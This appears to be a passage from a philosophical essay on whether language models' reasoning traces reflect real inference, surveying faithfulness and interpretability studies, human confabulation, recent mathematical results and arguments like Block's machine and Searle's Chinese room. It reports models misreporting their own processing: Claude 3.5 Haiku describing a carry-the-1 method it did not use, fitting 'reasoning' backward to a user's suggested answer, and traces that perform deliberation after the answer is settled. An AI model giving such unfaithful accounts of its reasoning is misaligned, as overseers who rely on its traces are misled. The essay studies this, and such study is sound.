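Here $y^*$ is the model's answer after the full trace, $C$ is everything in the trace before the step, and a prime marks a version with altered numbers. The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are intact, and the second shows whether the step can still affect the answer when the earlier steps are altered.

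Suppose a model writes "Four threes cost £8" and then answers £2 with a probability of 0.95. Changing the £8 to £7 lowers this to 0.55. When the step follows an altered first sentence, the probability is 0.70 with £8 and 0.30 with £7. Both differences are 0.40, so the step scores 0.40. Altering a later line, such as "Check: £8 and £2 make £10", might change the probability by no more than 0.004 in either case. That line would score below 0.005, and Zhao and colleagues would call it decorative.

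On the MATH set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative in this sense, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the Nemotron model's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces, which cut its average trace on MATH from 732 tokens to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

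These results show that much of a typical trace is dispensable. They also count against the work claim as a general claim, because the high-scoring steps did affect the answers, and the researchers altered only the content of those steps. But many steps may matter more than their scores suggest. If a trace mentions the £8 three times, altering one mention leaves two correct ones, so each line can look decorative even though the model relies on the £8.

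The method also makes the model answer immediately, so it misses any effect a step would have had on later steps. Deleting lines from a finished trace has a similar weakness. A model may not need "Try subtracting the cost" once the subtraction is in the trace, but it might never have written the subtraction without that line.

Whether a model uses a written step also depends on more than the step's wording. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a model wrote a correct check but ignored it and gave a wrong answer based on altered earlier steps. When they shifted the network's internal state at the words of the check, without changing the text, the model gave the right answer in up to 51% of cases.

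### A sentence that changed the outcome

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how a sentence in a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. The researchers cut the reasoning just before the sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence, leaving out runs in which the model replaced it with one that meant much the same thing.

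One problem asked how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first expected 5 × 4 = 20. That is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Between sentences 6 and 12, the model's chance of eventually giving the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to ordinary decimal form first, and its chance of success rose sharply. The conversion gave:

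$$6\,(16^4 + 16^3 + 16^2 + 16 + 1) = 419{,}430, \qquad 2^{18} \le 419{,}430 < 2^{19}$$

A number in that range has 19 binary digits. The model flagged the conflict with its earlier figure of 20, checked its arithmetic and eventually wrote that leading zeros don't count. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would not have revealed that sentence's importance, because the sentence contains a plan and no result.

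Across twenty traces, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered one influenced the answer more than calculations did. Once a model has decided to subtract £8 from £10, it will almost always write £2, so having it rewrite that line rarely changes anything, even though the calculation may still be necessary.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. They used ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so a sentence could easily affect whether the model succeeded. If a model always solves a problem, hardly any sentence could matter by this measure, whether or not the model was using its trace.

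### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much the role of a trace depends on difficulty. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal states, to predict which of four answers the model would finally give. They also interrupted the model at various points to make it answer, and used a second language model to judge whether the trace so far had settled on an answer. If the probe or the interrupted model gives the final answer long before a reader could find it in the text, the trace does not show how far the model has got.

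This happened often on MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall. One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such writing "performative". *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of them work, adds that they don't mean the model is deceiving anyone.

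On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the interrupted model and the reader all started near chance and improved together. To compare the two sets, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, at 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller models also needed more of their traces to settle on answers to the recall questions, which suggests that the contrast depends on how hard a question is for the particular model.

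The rest of the trace may still be useful after an early prediction, just as a pupil who already expects the change to be £2 may check it and find a mistake. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one answer rose to about 90%. Step 38 of the trace mentioned a difference between two versions of the language, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Such reversals seem to be fairly rare. Goodfire reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of its tokens on the recall questions and 33% on the science questions, with little loss of accuracy.

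The same study also measured turning points such as "wait" and "aha", which Kambhampati and colleagues regard as imitations of a change of mind. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on the recall questions, they were about twice as common when the probe was not confident throughout, so they carry some information about the network's state. But they are poor reports of particular events, because they didn't reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's prediction.

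### Intermediate results inside the network

A probe can show that an answer is available without showing how the network reached it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", but the researchers found a representation of Texas inside the network that helped to produce the answer. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model said "Sacramento".

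The model's method for addition was less familiar. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as schools teach. That explanation was false, but both pathways depended on the two numbers, so the model had not simply guessed.

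In another case, the researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model couldn't calculate such a cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Inside the network, the 0.8 had come from the suggested answer, as the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The trace is a very poor report of this process, since it presents the starting point as the conclusion. But the step from 4 to 0.8 still depended on both the suggested answer and the problem, and if it was an inference, the trace contains that inference in reverse.

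### A whiteboard and a failing memory

A trace can therefore be useful to a model without describing what the model does. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give a general account of how this is possible. They imagine someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The words would have to let the person continue the work after each reset, but they could do this without recording the thinking that produced them.

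In computing, a "state" is the information that a process needs in order to continue, and for a language model that is the text so far. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program multiplies the earlier numbers in pairs, working inwards from both ends, and adds the products. It gets the sixth number from the first five:

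$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, but that list doesn't explain how the program got there, because it gives only results and not the method. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but the list would mislead readers.

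The point about missing methods clearly applies to language models. The point about codes is only a possibility, which researchers can test by changing "£8" to "£7". If "£8" were a code for something else, the answer would probably not change to £3. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on so much human text may make models more likely to use words with their usual meanings.

The whiteboard comparison also makes the text seem more important than it is. A model can draw on its internal results for every earlier position as well as on the words, as it does with filler dots. To match this, a person in the room would have to repeat all their earlier thinking at once whenever they looked at the board.

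Levy and colleagues also state flatly that traces are not faithful explanations. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because most of the pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues tested showed no sign of unfaithfulness and DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal states on hard science questions.

The account is compatible with the model inferring. The person in the room infers at every visit, even though the board is only a state and may be in a private code. The Catalan program runs in the same kind of loop, and few people would say that it infers anything. So a trace can be a state whether or not there is a reasoner. Whether there is one depends on what the model does with the text each time, which is also the deciding factor in the philosophical accounts of inferring.

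### People who give the wrong reasons

If a model's unfaithful reports showed that nobody was inferring, the same argument should apply to people's unfaithful reports. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often give false accounts of why they did something. In one of their own experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Of these shoppers, 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% preferred the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

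An older experiment they discuss is even closer to the tests with hints. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord moving, as if by accident. They then usually solved the problem within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor said the idea had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

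Later experiments on "choice blindness" went further by getting people to explain choices they had never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph, then asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

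Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people in such situations work out a plausible cause of their behaviour from common ideas about why people do things, rather than observing the actual cause. People who never took part tend to make the same guesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's remark about carrying the 1 fits this pattern, since it is the usual explanation of how people add.

These people were explaining something they had already done, while a trace comes before the answer, so a closer comparison is a person who thinks aloud while solving a problem. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that this kind of talk is more reliable than explanations given afterwards. Alona Fyshe, in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), written for the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, says we can safely assume that people's words usually match their thoughts when they think aloud. Chalmers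 more carefully says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that thinking aloud often, but not always, gives some insight into a person's reasoning. Models' traces may well be less faithful than people's spoken thoughts, though none of these studies measured both in the same way.

Maier's participants still solved the problem. They saw that a swinging cord would come within reach, even if their later reports, such as the one about monkeys, were wrong about how they saw it. If a model's false report showed that there was no reasoner, their false reports would show that they had inferred nothing. Unfaithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a model's written reasoning is text without a reasoner.

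A defender of the subject claim can reply that we have other reasons to think that people infer, while the trace was supposed to be our reason to think that a model does. The reply is fair against anyone who treats the trace as testimony. If a model can write "So the change is £2" when the £2 came from somewhere else, the word "so" is not enough to show that anything inferred the change from the cost.

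The human experiments don't supply the missing evidence, because someone who gives a false explanation may or may not have reasoned. Maier's participants had reasoned their way to a solution and misreported what prompted it. The shoppers may not have reasoned at all when they preferred the stockings on the right. A model that gives Ana £2 and then describes a subtraction could be like either group.

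## Does success on hard problems show that there is a reasoner?

Maier's participants solved the problem, which showed that they had worked something out, whatever they said about it afterwards. Similarly, a language model's trace may be an unreliable account of how it solved a problem, but if the model keeps solving problems that it could not have solved by luck or from memory, something in it must be reasoning.

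### Three results from 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 97.6% on Tier 4. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the current version has 41 private Tier 4 problems, so the score corresponds to 40 right answers.

OpenAI had seen some of the problems in an earlier version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that the company funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro, an older model, solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the problems Epoch had held back. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that access helped.

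The other two results settled questions that nobody had been able to answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives $n-1$ pairs and a square grid about $2n$. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with this many pairs for some constant $C$:

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

As $n$ grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ stays fixed. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. A group of outside mathematicians checked the model's proof. It uses algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had not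 expected to matter here.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Roughly, the hypothesis says that we can estimate the number of primes up to $n$ by giving each whole number $x$ a chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, and that the error is never much larger than $\sqrt{n}$. Up to a million, this estimate gives about 78,630 primes, and the true number is 78,498. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

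No system could have looked up the answers to these two questions. Luck is also a poor explanation, since one bad step can ruin a long proof. It seems more likely that something in the system kept track of what followed from what, and many accounts hold that reasoning is nothing more than this.

The Riemann proof is the most famous of the three results but the least useful for this argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge therefore certainly did some of the inferring. The unit distance model had no such partner, and apparently neither did the model behind most of the 377 results that OpenAI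 released in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

Such successes are still far from routine. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 of Erdős's open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. But no mathematician had solved these problems, so the failures don't distinguish the model from people who reason.

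De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that proofs exist to give people insight they can share, and that 17 million lines of code have not yet done this. A pupil whose working is illegible may still have done the arithmetic. Similarly, their objection concerns what mathematicians gain and doesn't count against there being a reasoner in the system.

### A machine that looks everything up

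In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse as sensibly as a person but have no intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed time, such as an hour. When someone types a remark, A, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with A and prints the next line, B. If the person answers C, it finds a conversation that starts with A, B and C, and prints the next line.

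The machine would answer the question about Ana's pens by printing the sentences about threes and pounds and then "£2", because a programmer had put them on the list. Block thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'. He knew that nobody could build it, but he was arguing against defining intelligence as just the capacity to reply sensibly, and a counterexample only has to be possible to refute a definition.

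So correct outputs don't by themselves prove that whatever produced them is intelligent. But Block's machine is a bad explanation of the unit distance result, because a person has to write its entries, and in 2025 nobody could have written the entry for that result.

Nor is any real model such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 100 tokens is:

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

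A lookup table of 100-token strings would be too large to store, even without the gibberish that makes up nearly all of them. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{100}$ strings, and many traces run to thousands of tokens. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, and even DeepSeek V3 has fewer than $10^{12}$ weights.

Rothschild (2025) similarly argues in *Language and Thought* that there isn't enough text in the world for models to answer most questions by repeating a passage from their training data that already contains both the question and the reply. To copy a reply from some other passage, a model would first have to choose a suitable one, which Rothschild considers a very hard inference problem in itself.

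Mathematically, a language model is equivalent to a table. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that the vocabulary and context length are finite, so someone could in principle write a model out with one row of next-token probabilities per context. The model doesn't store these rows but computes them from its weights as needed. Højer still denies that models reason, partly because nothing in their training ensures that they treat logically equivalent contexts alike.

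That is a good reason to check a model's answers, but it would exclude people if used as a test for reasoning. Højer takes the standard from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

Showing that a model computes its answers doesn't show that it infers them. The till computes Ana's change, rather than looking it up in a list of every possible purchase, but it doesn't infer it.

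### Puzzles that defeated the models of 2025

If a model has grasped a method, it should be able to apply it to larger or less familiar cases. Two studies from 2025 found that models often couldn't.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs that the solver has to move from one of three pegs to another. The solver moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore:

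$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. A simulator checked every move the models proposed. On harder versions of each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero, which the researchers called a "complete accuracy collapse". As the models approached that point, they began to write shorter traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with five discs but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few such puzzles in training.

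Some of the collapse may come from small errors accumulating over many moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time, but the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, these figures fall to 73% and almost zero. A person who fully understood the method would also make slips over that many moves. Critics added that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution. Neither point explains the shorter traces or the failure with 11 moves, which remain evidence that these models did not apply a general method reliably.

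Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained their models from scratch, which gave them more control over what the models had seen. Their tasks were simple operations on letters, such as moving each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet or rotating a word so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. In a simplified example from Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the model has to move each letter of ABCD forward one place, twice. Its trace should contain BCDE and its answer should be CDEF.

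The model had trouble when a test combined familiar operations in a new way. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that it also failed on words of three or five letters after training on words of four, sometimes adding or removing letters to fit the usual pattern. A little more training fixed each problem but not the others. The researchers concluded that language models are "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

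Goedecke objects that these tasks involve computation but no reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one. That standard is too strict, because a pupil can infer Ana's change without considering any alternative. He argues more convincingly that results from such a small model may not carry over to a large one. The model had about 600,000 weights, roughly a millionth as many as DeepSeek V3.

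Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed Apple's findings to Quanta Magazine, blaming a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also said it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests he wasn't relying on a repeat of the experiment.

Later tests support him on unfamiliar problems more broadly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserves more of its earlier work. On 96% of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person. It wrote down the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This is very different from adding a letter to a three-letter word because training words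 had four. These results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra could carry out 1,023 moves without a slip, since learning rules quickly and applying them without error are different abilities.

### Retrieval, inference or simulation?

Subbarao Kambhampati proposes that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that a model trained on many examples of written steps combines them into a plausible result. Writing out the steps helps the model in the way that mumbling a few words can jog someone's memory. Newer models have more examples and better training signals, so they can follow longer chains of steps, but in his view they mostly haven't learned the underlying algorithms.

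The unit distance proof partly fits this account. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bubeck himself says that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. Its tools were already in the literature, and only their use on this problem was new. But after retrieving a theorem about number fields, one still has to work out how to turn it into an arrangement of points. The model had to adapt each tool to the problem, and the adapted pieces had to fit together.

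Kambhampati also points out that ordinary software often checks a model's output. A checker can make a system look more reliable than the model inside it by throwing away bad attempts, but it can't account for the good ones. If a model wrote tokens at random, it would have one chance in $10^{470}$ of producing a given string of 100, so generating and checking random attempts would take far too long to find that string.

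The word "approximate" therefore has to cover a lot. If approximate retrieval includes recognising that a new problem resembles old ones in relevant ways, it is close to what Buckner counts as the simplest kind of inference, like the lioness's judgement about the giraffe in the sand. Kambhampati could be right about how models work even if the subject claim is false.

Rothschild takes nearly the opposite view. He writes that once we see that models aren't parroting their training data, the conclusion that they can perform inference "needs little argument". By his standard, a model performs inference if it reaches reasonably good conclusions across a wide range of subjects by something more than memorisation. In one of his examples, ChatGPT has to predict what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. Rothschild wrote in 2025 that models were weak at careful mathematics.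 That is no longer true, which strengthens his case.

His standard excludes Block's machine, which only retrieves stored responses, and the till, which only does sums. It also excludes the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Breadth is good evidence that a system isn't relying on one special procedure. But if Boghossian is right that inferring requires control over one's conclusions, a system could draw good conclusions about every subject without inferring anything. Rothschild's conclusion needs little argument only if one already accepts a less demanding account of inference.

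Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, openly accept such an account. They think some reasoning is just a behaviour, and that a model can learn it by imitating people who reason well, much as children do. Models use their own output to find and correct mistakes, which a parrot can't do, so Kempt and Lavie want to drop the parrot metaphor. They still deny that models understand what they write, but they regard understanding and intention as useful, not as required for all reasoning.

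Their title raises the question of which simulations are also real instances of what they simulate. A simulated addition produces a real total, whereas a simulated storm produces no real rain. Reasoning resembles addition because it produces a conclusion, and a simulated proof that passes every check is a proof. But if reasoning is also something that happens to a thinker, a simulation could produce the conclusion without a thinker.

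Block's machine is a harder problem for Kempt and Lavie. It shows the same behaviour as a model, including the corrections, so a purely behavioural account would have to call it a reasoner. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", which might exclude the machine, because all its answers come from its programmers. But if the definition does exclude it, behaviour alone can't show whether something reasons, because that depends on how it produces its answers.

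*Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, a 2026 position paper, explicitly requires a valid process as well as right answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a practical reason for such a requirement when she told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to be right for the right reasons so that they can also trust it where nobody can check the result.

The requirement is difficult to apply because the trace and the network may contain different processes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's remark about carrying the 1 was false, for example, but the method it used to add was sensible. A valid process is also the wrong test for whether anyone infers. Keller and Klein inferred the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019 by steps that didn't prove it, while the till subtracts flawlessly without inferring anything. The requirement can separate good reasoning from bad, or a reliable machine from an unreliable one,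 but it doesn't show whether there is a reasoner.

### What a solved problem is evidence against

How much a success counts against a claim depends on how surprising the success would be if the claim were true. In symbols, for a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The last fraction gives the odds on $H$ before the evidence, and the fraction before it gives how far the evidence should change them. Let $E$ be the unit distance proof. If a model only stitched word forms together according to how often they occur together, it would be extremely unlikely to produce a long, new and correct proof. The earlier fraction is therefore tiny, and the proof is very strong evidence against the parrot description. Aaronson relied on this contrast when he announced the Riemann proof as the work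 of "stochastic parrots", though many readers missed the irony. A defender can weaken the description until it allows any output, but it then implies nothing about what a model can do.

The meaning claim makes no such prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye already accept that people can gain knowledge from meaningless strings, and a proof could be one of them.

Success on hard problems is only indirectly relevant to the work claim. A long proof probably requires a model to store results in its trace. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its earlier work, which also suggests that it relies on stored results, although the software changed how the model handled long conversations too. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. A right answer alone doesn't show how many of the written steps the model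 used.

How much the unit distance proof counts against the subject claim depends on what a subject has to be. If the claim means that nothing in the system responds to the content of the premises, the proof is almost as surprising as it is for a parrot, and it counts heavily against the claim. But someone who follows Boghossian means that the system has no control over its conclusions and can't be responsible for them. Such a system could write the same proof, so the fraction stays close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Solving a hundred more of Erdős's problems would not change this, because the solutions would not show whether the model could have concluded otherwise for a reason of its own.

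## If something is reasoning, what could it be?

Boghossian's test is whether a thinker could have concluded otherwise for a reason. For a language model, the thinker could be the stored weights, one running copy of them, a single conversation, the person-like character in the text, or the whole system with its tools. According to the subject claim, none of these infers anything, so the claim is only as strong as the weakest argument against any of them.

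If something reasoned its way to Ana's £2, it would have to last from the premises to the conclusion and combine the premises. On accounts like Boghossian's and Brandom's, other people would also have to be able to hold it to what it had said.

### Weights and machines

The weights last long enough to be the reasoner, since they stay the same throughout a trace and often for months, but they don't contain Ana's prices. The same weights may be serving thousands of other conversations, including one in which a user insists that Ana paid with a £5 note. If the weights were the reasoner, they would have to accept conflicting claims about what Ana paid at the same time. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sets the abstract model aside because abstract things can't cause anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes the similar point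 that weights are just numbers until a machine calculates with them.

A running copy does calculate, and the cost and the payment can both affect the token it is computing. One copy will usually last long enough to write a trace of three sentences, but it may not last through a longer conversation, because companies spread a chat over several processors and can move it between them without the user noticing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch observes that ten exchanges could involve ten copies in ten data centres, and he concludes that the companion people feel they are talking to is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out and criticises his argument.

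Birch adds that many models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some parts of the network process each token. This matters less than it may seem, because in the usual design every token still goes through the same attention layers, which bring the premises together. A pupil is also one person, even though different parts of her brain may deal with words and numbers.

### One conversation on many machines

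Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread. One copy of a model is the successor of another if it receives the conversation so far as its context. A thread is a series of such copies, each taken only for the time it spends on one step:

$$(I_1, t_1) \rightarrow (I_2, t_2) \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow (I_n, t_n)$$

Here $I_k$ is the copy that handles step $k$, $t_k$ is the period in which it does so, and each arrow means "passes the conversation on to". Chalmers uses the term "virtual entity" for the thing that users talk to. An online shopping basket is another example, since it remains the same basket although many servers take turns storing it.

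A thread lasts as long as the conversation and keeps the premises in its text. Within it, a user can point out a contradiction and get a correction. Once the conversation ends, nothing remains that could be held to the earlier statements.

Birch doubts that a written record is enough to make one lasting individual. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at each visit. Even a full transcript of the last appointment doesn't make the new doctor the same person as the old one. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions, so the second would be psychologically continuous with the first. The reasoning in Ana's sum might not need that continuity, because a doctor can draw her own conclusion from a colleague's notes.

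Chalmers allows a thread to continue when a company switches to another model partway through. Congdon imagines GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet writing alternate tokens, expects the result to be coherent, and proposes that threads, if they exist at all, last for only one token. A thread that short could still infer Ana's change, but it couldn't write a long proof. Congdon's example doesn't force anyone to accept such short threads, though. If two pupils wrote alternate words of a sum, that wouldn't show that a pupil working alone is a new pupil at every word.

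### The man with the rulebook

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is the best-known argument that a machine running a program understands nothing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers take his replies for a native speaker's. If someone asks about Ana's pens, he passes back the symbols for £2 without knowing that the question is about a purchase. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

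The man in the room makes many inferences, but they are about shapes and rules. According to the systems reply, any others would belong to the whole system. The man corresponds to the processor, the rulebook to the weights, and his sheets of paper to the trace. The system may understand Chinese although he doesn't, just as the pupil can subtract although none of her nerve cells can.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that anything in his head that understood Chinese would have to be him. If someone asked him in English how much change Ana gets, he would say he had never heard of her, but he would write the right answer if they asked in Chinese. The information about Ana affects only his Chinese replies, which is a reason to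 distinguish the man from the system he is running, though it doesn't show that the system understands anything. The Chinese room is therefore a good argument that the hardware isn't the reasoner, but a much weaker argument that the thread or the whole system isn't.

The system around a current model often includes tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model might send "10 − 8" to the calculator and copy the 2 into its answer. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator still infers the change if she understands why she should subtract, but the calculator infers nothing. Tools therefore change which part of the system does the arithmetic, but they can't make the system a reasoner if the rest of it wasn't one. If the system also includes the company, it includes people who can take responsibility for mistakes, as a shop does for errors at its till.

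### Deep and shallow beliefs

Many accounts of inference also require the reasoner to have beliefs. Frankish divides theories of belief into deep and shallow. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state that represents something and takes part in reasoning. On a shallow theory, to believe that the pens cost £8 is to be disposed to respond, across a wide range of situations, in ways that would be appropriate if they did.

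Philosophers have proposed that a state represents something because it carries information about that thing, because the thing caused it, because the two have matching structures, or because carrying the information is its function. If a state in the network varied with the cost, and training had shaped it to supply the cost when needed, it would plausibly count as representing the cost under several of these theories. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have representations. They are more tentative about whether models have beliefs and desires, because these also require robust dispositions to act.

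The most influential shallow theory is Daniel Dennett's, which Frankish adopts because it gives models the best chance of having beliefs. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will do what it is designed to do. From the intentional stance, you work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act rationally. For example, you might predict that a thirsty animal will walk to a pool it can see, unless it thinks a predator is nearby. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour you can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

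Dennett adds that the intentional stance has to let us predict something we can't feasibly predict from the physical or design stance, and that we shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from anything else, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. We don't need to attribute any beliefs to the till, because we can predict every receipt from its design.

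To find out whether a chatbot is different, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. It told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by treating the chatbot as believing that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial it said he married in Paris, so the belief wasn't very stable.

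But shallow beliefs are not enough for inference. Dennett's theory doesn't require beliefs to occur as separate events inside a system, so it could justify saying that a model believes the pens cost £8 and believes the change is £2 without showing that the first belief led to the second. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply, would also be easy to predict from the intentional stance.

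### A player with one desire

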